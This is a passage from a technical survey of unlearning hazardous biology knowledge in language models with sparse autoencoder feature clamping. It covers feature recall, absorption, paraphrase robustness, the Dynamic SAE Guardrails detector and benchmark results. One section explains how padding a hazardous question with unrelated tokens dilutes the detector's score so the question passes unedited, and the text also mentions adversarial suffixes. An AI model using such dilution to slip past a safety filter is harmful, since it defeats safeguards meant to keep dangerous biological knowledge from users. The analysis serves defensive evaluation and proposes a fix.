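Testing features one at a time can also miss knowledge that several of them share. If either of two features is enough for the model to answer, clamping just one may change nothing, so both would get a low score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related weakness in selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores. Across several steering methods and tasks, these were not the best features to use. Features whose directions were similar to that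 of a probe for the target behaviour were about equally effective for steering. The paper suggests adding such features to the selection, since an SAE may have split one concept among them. For unlearning, this is a reason to test similar features together as well as individually.

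## Whether the features fire when they should

Farrell and colleagues' clamp has no effect on tokens where its feature is inactive. If a virology feature fires on a textbook account of an experiment but not on a casual description of it, the clamp won't stop the model from answering the casual version. Dynamic SAE Guardrails has the same weakness because it intervenes only when enough tokens activate the selected features.

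### Precision and recall

A feature's precision is the share of its activations that really concern the subject. Its recall is the share of cases of the subject on which it fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of cases where the feature fires correctly, $FP$ the number where it fires on something else, and $FN$ the number it misses. In unlearning, low precision causes side effects and low recall leaves knowledge in place.

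Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages on culturing viruses, and a feature fires on 500 of them and on 10 passages on other topics. Its precision is 98% and its recall is 50%. Someone who reads the 20 passages with the highest activations will probably find that all 20 are about culturing viruses, and will have no reason to suspect that the feature misses the other 500. SAEBench's interpretability score has the same limitation. Its positive examples come from passages on which the feature fires, so a missed passage can appear only by chance, among the random examples.

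The relevant measure for a group of features is joint recall, the share of passages that at least one of them catches. Two features that each catch half the passages could together catch anything from half to all of them, depending on how many of the same passages they miss.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common such gaps are. They showed a language model 15 snippets of text that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts were a fair test, since annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate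 a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

Only 6% of these interpretable features failed to fire on half or more of the new texts, but the test left out the features that matter most for a narrow subject. To be tested, a feature needed at least 15 examples in two million tokens and had to fire reliably on short snippets, which excluded 79% of the features in this SAE. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million, which offsets some of the benefit of a large dictionary.

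### Absorption

One cause of low recall is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated with spelling in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activation, to recognise words beginning with S, and looked for an SAE feature with a similar direction. Feature 6510 matched the probe well and fired on most of these words, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which seems to represent the word "short", fired instead. Farrell and colleagues used the same SAE to unlearn biology in gemma-2-2b-it.

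Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" signal. Setting feature 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

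Training encourages absorption because it rewards sparsity. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". Two separate features can reconstruct the word as $a + b$, but a single feature with direction $a + b$ does it equally well with one active feature instead of two, so the general feature can stay off. In an artificial test, a general feature was present in 25% of activations and a specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. The SAE learned the right direction for the general feature but did not activate it when the specific one was present, so the general feature had perfect precision and 80% recall.

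Biology has many such hierarchies. Text about influenza is always about a virus, so an SAE may build the virus direction into an influenza feature and leave the virus feature inactive on those passages. Clamping the virus feature would then miss text about influenza. Clamping the influenza feature as well would help, but a method that selects only 10 or 20 features cannot include one for every virus.

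To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the probe classifies correctly although every feature for that letter is inactive. They then estimate how much each of the other features contributes to the spelling. A word counts as absorbed if one feature's contribution is clearly larger than the rest and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

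The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed signal or the general feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the spelling information to a later token.

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. In Gemma Scope, features from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. Choosing a higher L0 might therefore help an unlearning edit catch cases it would otherwise miss, but also cause more side effects.

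*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the Matryoshka design substantially reduces absorption on SAEBench. The newer Gemma Scope 2 collection uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), so its general features may have fewer gaps than those of the original collection. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too, so reducing absorption doesn't fully solve the problem.

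### Features that drop out after rewording

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features keep firing when only the wording changes. GPT-4o paraphrased short texts, and people checked that the meaning was the same. The sensitivity of feature $i$ is the probability that it fires on a paraphrase $x'$, given that it fired on the original text $x$:

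$$S_i = P\big(f_i(x') > 0 \,\big|\, f_i(x) > 0\big)$$

Two TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small differed in size. The smaller had 3,072 features, of which at most 32 could fire at once, and the larger had 12,288, of which at most 128 could. The sensitivity of rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, was 0.650 in the smaller SAE and 0.585 in the larger. For common features, which fire on at least half of activations, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. The high sensitivity of common features is less impressive than it looks, because a feature that fires on most text will usually fire on a paraphrase whatever it represents.

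To separate the effect of dictionary size from that of $k$, the number of features allowed to fire, they trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$. These are the average sensitivities of rare features:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

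Increasing $k$ made rare features less reliable, while size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so anyone choosing SAEs by reconstruction would have picked those with the least reliable rare features.

In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop out of the top $k$ because other features outscore it, even if its own score hardly changes. A feature's margin is the distance between its score and the cutoff for the top $k$. In one example, a text described the band BIGBANG as transcending language, and GPT-4o paraphrased this as surpassing language barriers. One rare feature barely made the top $k$ on the original, ranking 128th with a margin of 0.022, but dropped out on the paraphrase, where it ranked 155th.

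A feature's margin, its distance from the cutoff, predicted whether it would drop out after paraphrasing. Among the one-eighth of features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the one-eighth farthest from it. When a feature that dropped out was paired with one that stayed, the dropout had the smaller margin 73% of the time at layer 8 and 75% to 85% at six other layers.

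Most unlearning studies use JumpReLU SAEs, where each feature has its own threshold and doesn't compete with others for a place, but how far an activation is above its threshold still matters. In a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-9B, paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the activations closest to the threshold and 1.5% of those farthest from it. The overall rate works out to about 24%. Many of the lost activations were weak, but with a large clamp, missing a weak activation loses nearly as much of the edit as missing a strong one.

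#### The proposed repair

Huang and colleagues propose adding a term to SAE training. It takes the features that are active on the original text and penalises any whose score on the paraphrase fails to beat its nearest competitors by a small margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)}\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of features active on the original, $a_i(x')$ is feature $i$'s score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the scores just below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is the required margin, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The bracket is set to zero when it is negative.

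The new term raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts that Huang and colleagues used to choose the settings. On 856 new texts, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. Reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). A cruder approach, widening the gap at the cutoff for every text, quadrupled the error and reduced sensitivity to 0.428. The new term did much less for other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B, which is within the noise.

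Much of the gain in GPT-2 may come from features firing more often. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed active on the paraphrase from 69% to 76%, but it also raised the share that fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45% to 51%. The gap between the two grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 points. In unlearning, such a repair might catch more of the forget set but add almost as many side effects.

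The 45% also suggests that the test differs from the conditions in which a clamp operates, because features that fire on at most 5% of activations should not fire on nearly half of unrelated texts. This probably happened because Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on single tokens, which are also what a clamp acts on, but ran the paraphrase test on the average activation over a whole text. About three quarters of the working features in the larger SAE fired too seldom to count even as rare, and a feature for culturing viruses would probably be among them.

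Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that sensitivity increases when more features are active. They worked with single tokens and mostly tested each feature on texts resembling its strongest examples, which are far from any cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted every activation, and a larger $k$ admits more weak ones, so both findings could be right. Lowering L0 to make features more stable would be premature, especially since Chanin and colleagues found that recall tends to fall as L0 does.

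Stability under paraphrase doesn't guarantee recall either. A virus feature that never fires on influenza could have a perfect sensitivity score, because the score covers only texts on which the feature originally fired.

### SAEs trained on a different model

Most published SAEs are trained on base models, which have only learned to predict text. Unlearning experiments often use chat versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAEs for gemma-2b-it, but for gemma-2-2b-it they used one from Gemma Scope.

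SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat model's activations well too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that base SAEs worked almost as well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B as SAEs trained specially for them. Base SAEs failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount, so Farrell and colleagues were right to train new SAEs for that model. For the 9B chat version of Gemma 2, *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model.

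Even in the successful cases, the base SAEs reconstructed a few unusually large activations very badly, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues fixed this for Mistral by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens, whereas training a new SAE took 800 million. They did not check whether the features kept their meaning.

An SAE can reconstruct two models' activations well while using different features for each. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs trained on base models to six chat models, and reconstruction was only 7 to 8% worse. But on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, the Jaccard overlap between the two models' active features was 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active at a time, the models shared about 18 to 67. Some of this difference may come from weak features near the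 cutoff, which even a paraphrase can displace.

The difference was larger for harmful instructions. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most to such instructions in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and the 64 that responded most in the chat version, and only five were on both lists. Selecting features by running the forget set through the base model is therefore risky if the edits will be made to the chat model.

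Other kinds of fine-tuning may disturb fewer features. When *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning, the changes were concentrated in a small subset of features. The layer can also matter: *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that base SAEs transferred to the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that most of a representation survives fine-tuning, though safety training can alter the parts it targets. Safety training often targets hazardous biology, so features for that topic may be among the less stable.

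### Quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, usually to save memory, and developers tend to accept the result if perplexity barely changes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and used the same layer-12 SAE to compare each feature's activations before and after rounding on the same 500,000 tokens. A feature counted as surviving if its activations before and after had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

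| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Damaged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features did not survive. Computed a second way, it also improved at six bits, where almost half of the features did not survive. These improvements are doubtful because the unquantized model had a perplexity of 459 by the main method and 46 by the second, both very high for a model of this size, which suggests a problem with the test. But even if perplexity really stayed flat or got slightly worse, it would have been a poor indicator of the change in the features.

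The change's effect on unlearning is less clear, because correlation compares how strongly a feature fires, whereas a clamp depends mainly on whether the feature fires at all. A feature with a correlation of 0.7 might still fire on every relevant token, or it might miss many of them. Duan did not test any edits and used simple rounding rather than the more careful methods common in practice. The study also excluded over half the SAE's features because they fire on fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

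At six bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. Together with the results on margins, this is a reason to choose, among otherwise equal candidates, the features that fire strongly on the forget set.

### Measuring recall on the forget set

Little of this evidence comes from unlearning experiments. The absorption results concern spelling, the paraphrase studies used general text, and the quantization study involved no unlearning. Gemma Scope SAEs did support some unlearning in gemma-2-2b-it, so imperfect transfer doesn't rule it out. A clamp could plausibly miss hazardous knowledge for any of these reasons, but nobody appears to have measured how much it misses.

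Anyone planning an edit can measure the recall of the selected features directly, without training a new SAE:

1. Set aside forget-set passages that played no part in selecting the features. Have a language model rewrite each one in several ways, such as in plainer words or as a question from a user, and have someone who knows the subject check that the meaning is the same.
2. Run the originals and the rewrites through the exact model that will be edited. For each passage, record which of the selected features fire, on how many tokens, and how far above their thresholds.
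3. Do the same with retain-set passages on related subjects. If the features fire on 90% of the forget passages but also on 80% of the retain passages, their recall is good and their precision is poor.
4. Read the forget passages on which none of the selected features fires. If many of them concern one topic, such as a particular family of viruses, absorption is a likely cause, and the features that do fire there are candidates to add. Test the new selection on fresh passages.
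5. After any fine-tuning or quantization, repeat the measurement with the same SAE and the same passages. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses an unchanged SAE in this way to track how features shift during training.

A few hundred passages are enough to detect a serious problem. If at least one selected feature fires on 270 of 300 independent passages, the recall is 90%, give or take about 3 percentage points. A drop to 80% after quantization would be very unlikely to happen by chance and would be a reason to reselect the features on the quantized model.

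## Suppressing features while the model runs

The simplest way to use the selected features is to clamp them each time the model runs, without changing its weights. Farrell and colleagues were the first to try this, in 2024. Clamping made gemma-2-2b-it fail many hazardous biology questions, but it also harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did. Two papers from 2025 change when the clamp applies. One of their methods, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, beat RMU by a wide margin, although much of its advantage probably comes from recognising hazardous questions rather than from what it then does to the features.

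### One feature and one question

The natural-selection feature described earlier, number 9163, comes from an SAE that Farrell and colleagues trained on 120 million tokens of web text. The SAE reads layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers. Their test question asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The right answer, option A, is that human activity puts bacteria under selective pressure. They clamped the feature at values from 0 to −200:

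| Clamp | Model's answer | Added loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 | None noticeable |
| −5 | A, almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A weakens and C gains | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | C, roughly constant | Grows by several orders of magnitude, but stays small |

Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp passed −30. Clamping just beyond −20 was therefore enough, and stronger clamping added damage without changing the answer further.

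Zeroing and negative clamping are different kinds of edit. The feature's activation peaked at 10.88 on WMDP text, so zeroing it subtracts at most 10.88 times its direction, while clamping it at −20 subtracts up to 31 times its direction. The clamp also puts the model in a state that no text could produce, because the encoder never outputs a negative activation. Zeroing removes the feature's contribution, but the model evidently had enough other information to answer correctly without it. The negative clamp also overrides some of that information.

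The clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 option orders, so the model still got five right. Farrell and colleagues would count a question as perfectly unlearned if the model got six or fewer right, the average from guessing, so this one passes. But the model wasn't guessing, because it put more than 99% of its probability on option C, that captive bats catch more infections because of their lower resistance to antibiotics. A model that had lost the knowledge should spread its probability over the four options. Farrell and colleagues distinguish edits that destroy knowledge from edits that replace it with a different answer, and on this question the edit looks like the second kind. They leave open which kind is easier or more desirable.

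The clamp may instead have left the model's knowledge of natural selection intact. Because the feature fires mainly on option A, the correct answer, clamping it may only disrupt how the model processes that option, and the model may then have picked the most plausible of the other three. One could test this by moving the phrase about selective pressure into a wrong option on another question. If the clamp only steers the model away from whichever option contains the phrase, it would not hurt the model's answer to that question and might even improve it.

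### Several features against RMU

For the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues used gemma-2-2b-it with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 3. They selected 10, 20 or 50 features with the frequency filter and clamped them at values from −1 to −100. They report that the model answered "1522/1273" questions correctly in every order of the answer choices. This is an obvious misprint, probably for 522, the number Muhamed and colleagues counted for the same model.

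The clamps could lower WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU, but they lowered MMLU accuracy more. On web text, however, they added less loss than RMU did. The two measures probably disagree because the filter only selects features that rarely fire on ordinary text. A severe effect on a few hundred tokens barely changes the average loss over 50,000, but a single badly placed edit in a multiple-choice test can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Average loss therefore understates the side effects of a method that edits a few tokens heavily.

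Clamping ten features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, though the number of features made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy. Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by a negative constant, so that the intervention was stronger when a feature was more active. Clamping to a fixed value gave similar unlearning with fewer side effects, especially when they suppressed several features at once.

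After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. A model that mostly picks the same letter can score near 25%, so such a score doesn't show that the model assigns equal probability to the options.

For gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the correct answer and discarding any that caused too many wrong MMLU answers when clamped. This gave slightly fewer side effects than the frequency filter. They also found that 3 to 5% of the features greatly increased the loss without affecting unlearning. They concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention would have to improve substantially before the approach could match fine-tuning.

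### Conditional clamping

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) changed the intervention in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They used the base model gemma-2-2b and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 7, again with about 16,000 features. They kept the frequency filter but compared hazardous biology papers with harmless ones, and excluded any feature that fired on more than about 0.01% of the harmless text.

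Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises the trigger so that the clamp applies only when a feature exceeds a small positive value. They adopted it because they observed that features are rarely at exactly zero. This is hard to reconcile with the SAE's design, because JumpReLU sets every score below a feature's threshold to exactly zero, and on an average token nearly all scores are below their thresholds. For the same reason, the higher trigger makes no difference to a feature whose threshold is already above it. The published settings for the best Clamp Prime model list the ordinary clamp, which applies to any value above zero. Judging by those settings, that model's result comes from Farrell's method with a different layer and retain set, using five features clamped at −300.

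The second method, Refusal Clamp, uses ten selected features only to determine when to act. If any of them exceeds 0.05 on a token, the method sets a different feature, number 15864, to −500. An automatic description links feature 15864 to refusal.

To rank the methods, Khoriaty and colleagues first calculate how much of the model's above-chance accuracy survives on each test:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(\epsilon,\ A_{\text{after}} - 0.25)}{\max(\epsilon,\ A_{\text{before}} - 0.25)}\right)$$

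They then combine the two results into a score that they call alignment, $R_{\text{MMLU}}\,(1 - R_{\text{WMDP}})$. It is 1 for a model that is reduced to guessing on WMDP and keeps everything on MMLU. Accuracies here are on unfiltered questions, so an unedited model is well below 100%:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
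| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

(The formula gives slightly higher scores for the two clamps if one applies it to these accuracies, 0.80 and 0.83, but the ranking is the same.)

Refusal Clamp has the best score by 0.016 because it lowers accuracy more on both tests. It keeps 94% of the original MMLU accuracy and Clamp Prime keeps 97%, so neither would have met the 99% requirement that Muhamed and colleagues set. A developer who cares about ordinary use would choose RMU from this table. The comparison also somewhat favours the clamps, because their selection used harmless biology as the retain set while RMU used WikiText. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the clamps' scores on subjects close to biology, such as human ageing.

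The refusal clamp sets feature 15864 to −500, which is puzzling because, if the feature promotes refusal, a negative value should make the model less inclined to refuse. The base model has also had no chat training, so it has little tendency to refuse that the clamp could strengthen. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to extract an answer with an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply, the edited model produced gibberish. The clamp seems to work by disrupting the model's computation in a way that has little to do with the feature's label.

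The trigger also covers topics outside hazardous biology. Labels for the ten features include the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA and respiratory illness, as well as cybersecurity threats, mental health during the pandemic, and safety rules for public spaces. A newspaper article from 2020 would activate several of them.

### How the Guardrails detector works

Dynamic SAE Guardrails looks at the whole prompt before it intervenes. Let $S$ be the set of selected features and $T$ the number of tokens in the text $x$. The detector computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires:

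$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f_i(h_t) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in S\,\big]$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute $\rho$ for every passage in the retain set.
2. Set the threshold $\tau$ at a high percentile of those values, usually the 95th, so that about 5% of retain passages exceed it.
3. When a prompt arrives, compute its $\rho$.
4. If $\rho$ is above $\tau$, set every selected feature to $-c$ on every token. Otherwise leave all the features as they are.

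Suppose there are two selected features and a retain set of 200 passages, of which 190 have a share of 0.12 or less. The threshold is then 0.12. A user asks a ten-token question about growing a virus. The first feature fires on tokens 3 and 4, and the second on tokens 4, 8 and 9. Together they cover four of the ten tokens, so $\rho$ is 0.4. This is above the threshold, so the method sets both features to −500 on all ten tokens. Farrell's clamp would have changed the first feature on two tokens and the second on three.

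Suppose another user asks a 30-token history question about smallpox, and the features fire on three tokens. Then $\rho$ is 0.10, so the method does not intervene, whereas Farrell's clamp would have edited those three tokens.

But if the first user surrounds the virus question with 30 tokens about the weather, $\rho$ falls from 4/10 to 4/40, which is 0.10 again, and the hazardous question also passes untouched. Anyone who knows how the detector works can dilute a prompt this way. An obvious defence would be to compute $\rho$ over a sliding window and act on the highest value.

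Using a raw count of active tokens instead of their share would resist dilution, but a long encyclopedia passage would score higher than a short question simply because it has more tokens. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two measures by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. WikiText and MMLU are both harmless, but the distance between them was 0.88 with the count, compared with 0.38 with the share. The distance between WikiText and the WMDP biology questions, which should be large, was 0.90 with the share but only 0.41 with the count.

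Dividing by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length. If each token independently has a probability $p$ of activating a selected feature, the variance of $\rho$ is $p(1-p)/T$, as Muhamed and colleagues note, so $\rho$ varies more for short prompts. If $p$ is 5% for harmless text, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless 1,000-token passages is about 0.06. A harmless 20-token prompt exceeds that threshold if two or more tokens are active, which happens 26% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, so the 26% is only illustrative, but a threshold set on long passages can easily be wrong for short questions.

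The detector adds little to the running time. It needs no second pass, because the model processes all the tokens of a prompt together and their activations at layer 3 are available before the later layers start. On prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, Guardrails increased the running time by between 3.6% and 7.3%. Almost all of the increase came from running the SAE, which Farrell's clamp also requires.

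### Results on hazardous questions

Muhamed and colleagues tested Guardrails on the 522 filtered biology questions. For each method, they report the best settings that met their 99% MMLU requirement. They also ran MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's conversation:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell's clamp | 59.22% | 99.03% | 7.33 |
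| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 7.21 |
| Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% | 7.78 |

The rise in the MT-Bench score with Guardrails is unlikely to be a real improvement, since the method is not supposed to affect responses to ordinary prompts. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.16, so either the grading is noisier than that or something else differed between the runs with and without Guardrails.

Muhamed and colleagues chose the best settings on the test questions, which inflates every method's score but doesn't explain Guardrails' lead. Their main search tried 48 combinations for Guardrails, 150 for Farrell's clamp and at least 280 for RMU, so Guardrails had the fewest chances to score well by luck. RMU did much worse on the 275 cybersecurity questions, leaving 88.00% of the answers correct. The team attributes this to the small forget set and reports that Guardrails kept its advantage on these questions.

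A simple calculation suggests how the biology score of 29.64% could arise. Suppose that the detector catches a fraction $d$ of the questions, that the clamp reduces the model to guessing on those, and that all the others stay correct. Then

$$0.2964 = (1 - d) + 0.25\,d$$

and $d$ is 0.94. A detector that caught 94% of the questions and then picked a letter at random would therefore produce the same score. The distances given above are compatible with this. At a threshold that flags 5% of WikiText, a total variation distance of 0.90 allows the detector to catch at most 95% of the WMDP questions.

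Side effects can be estimated the same way. An MMLU score of 99.34% means two wrong answers out of 305. If the model has a one-in-four chance of answering a flagged question correctly, the detector probably flagged about three questions. That is a false-positive rate near 1%, lower than the 5% one might expect from the threshold. Both wrong answers were on human ageing, while history, geography and computer science stayed at 100%. Ageing is the only one of the four subjects with much biology in it, so the two errors are weak evidence of how the method would do on ordinary biology questions.

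Performance didn't depend much on the amount of data. With anything from 20% to 80% of the original forget and retain sets, WMDP accuracy stayed below 40%. Clamp strength made little difference either. Accuracy was close to its lowest level with a clamp strength of −25 and was stable from −100 to −500.

### Removing books and news articles

A detector can easily tell WMDP questions from history questions. The MUSE benchmark is harder, because its forget and retain sets resemble each other. In the Books task, a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but remember a fan encyclopedia about them. In the News task, both sets are BBC articles. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on each collection for five epochs, then applied Guardrails with the same layer-3 SAE, 20 features and a clamp of −500.

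| Measure | Unedited | RMU | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim recall | 21.15 | 9.60 | 11.80 |
| News: knowledge to forget | 29.51 | 26.63 | 0.44 |
| News: knowledge to keep | 26.78 | 26.41 | 25.65 |
| Books: verbatim recall | 15.80 | 14.89 | 8.73 |
| Books: knowledge to forget | 33.90 | 32.59 | 1.79 |
| Books: knowledge to keep | 35.28 | 37.13 | 37.10 |

Guardrails nearly eliminated correct answers about the unwanted texts and left other knowledge almost intact. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains the model to do badly on the forget set, also reduced News knowledge to zero, but it lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep from 26.78 to 0.09.

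Recall of the exact wording fell by only about 44% in both tasks, so a publisher worried about copying could still object. MUSE also measures whether an attacker could tell that the model had once trained on the text. A score within 5% of zero is acceptable, but Guardrails scored 12.08 on News and −23.18 on Books. The positive score on News means that the method overshot, making the forgotten text look less familiar than text the model never saw, while the negative score on Books means that traces of the text remain.

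The News result is surprisingly good. The SAE was trained before the model was fine-tuned, and layer 3 is early in the model, so probably no feature represents membership in one set of BBC articles. The selected features may respond to topics or names that are more common in the forget set. A list of those features would settle this and show whether the method would still work with a forget set drawn at random from the same topics.

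Guardrails also kept about the same balance of forgetting and retention across four successive batches of News articles to forget, while the fine-tuning methods got worse with each batch. Because Guardrails leaves the weights alone, a new request changes only the list of features and the threshold, so damage from earlier requests doesn't build up in the model.

### Static against dynamic clamping

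To test what the detector contributes, Muhamed and colleagues kept their own selected features but replaced the dynamic clamp with Farrell's static one, which applies wherever a feature fires. With clamps stronger than −100, the static version removed the hazardous knowledge effectively but also lowered MMLU accuracy. The dynamic version lowered WMDP accuracy at least as much and kept MMLU accuracy above 99%.

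Setting the threshold above the 95th percentile of the retain set let more hazardous questions through, while setting it below the 90th triggered the clamp on more harmless ones.

This is good evidence that looking at the whole prompt helps, but it doesn't isolate the detector's effect, because dynamic clamping differs from static clamping in two ways. The detector leaves some prompts unedited, and in flagged prompts the method clamps every feature on every token, including the many tokens where the feature was inactive. The second change makes the edit far larger, which could explain why dynamic clamping sometimes removed more than static clamping. The detector alone could not cause this, since it can only reduce the number of prompts edited. Applying static clamping only to flagged prompts would separate the two effects.

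Clamping every token also compensates for some of the recall gaps described earlier. If a virus feature fires on half the relevant tokens in a question, a static clamp misses the other half. With Guardrails, the features only have to fire often enough to exceed the threshold.

### Is the threshold optimal?

Muhamed and colleagues support the detector with a theorem that a threshold on $\rho$ catches the most forget texts of any classifier with the same false-positive rate. The October 2026 version of their paper tightens the theorem's conditions enough for the proof to work.

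The proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, flagging the texts with the highest likelihood ratio (their probability under the forget distribution divided by their probability under the retain distribution) catches the most forget texts for a given number of false alarms. A threshold on $\rho$ does this only if the likelihood ratio depends on $\rho$ alone and never falls as $\rho$ rises, which the new version assumes.

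The weaker assumption that forget texts tend to have higher values of $\rho$ is not enough. Formally, this assumption is stochastic dominance, which means that for every cutoff, forget texts are at least as likely as retain texts to exceed it. As a counterexample, suppose $\rho$ can take only three values.

| Value of $\rho$ | Probability, retain texts | Probability, forget texts | Likelihood ratio |
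|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Forget texts dominate retain texts because they are more likely to reach at least the middle value (0.9 against 0.5) and equally likely to reach the high value. If the false-positive rate can be at most 10%, a classifier that flags only the middle value catches half the forget texts. A threshold can't flag the middle value without also flagging the high one, and flagging all the high values would already give a false-positive rate of 40%. To stay within the limit, it can at best flag a random quarter of the high values, which catches 10% of the forget texts.

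Something similar could happen with real text. A harmless list of bacterial species might activate biology features on nearly every token, while a practical question about growing one of them might get a middling score because it mixes technical terms with everyday words.

The other half of the condition, that any two prompts with the same $\rho$ have the same likelihood ratio, is even less realistic. In the example above, the smallpox question and the padded virus question both had a share of 0.10, but a classifier that also considered which features fired, and how strongly, might well tell them apart.

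Even if the condition held, the threshold would be optimal only for distinguishing the forget set from the retain set, which here is WikiText. A threshold that flags 5% of encyclopedia passages could still flag most of a nursing student's questions about infection, and the theorem does not rule this out. Muhamed and colleagues now point out that the false-positive rate on other kinds of text has to be measured.

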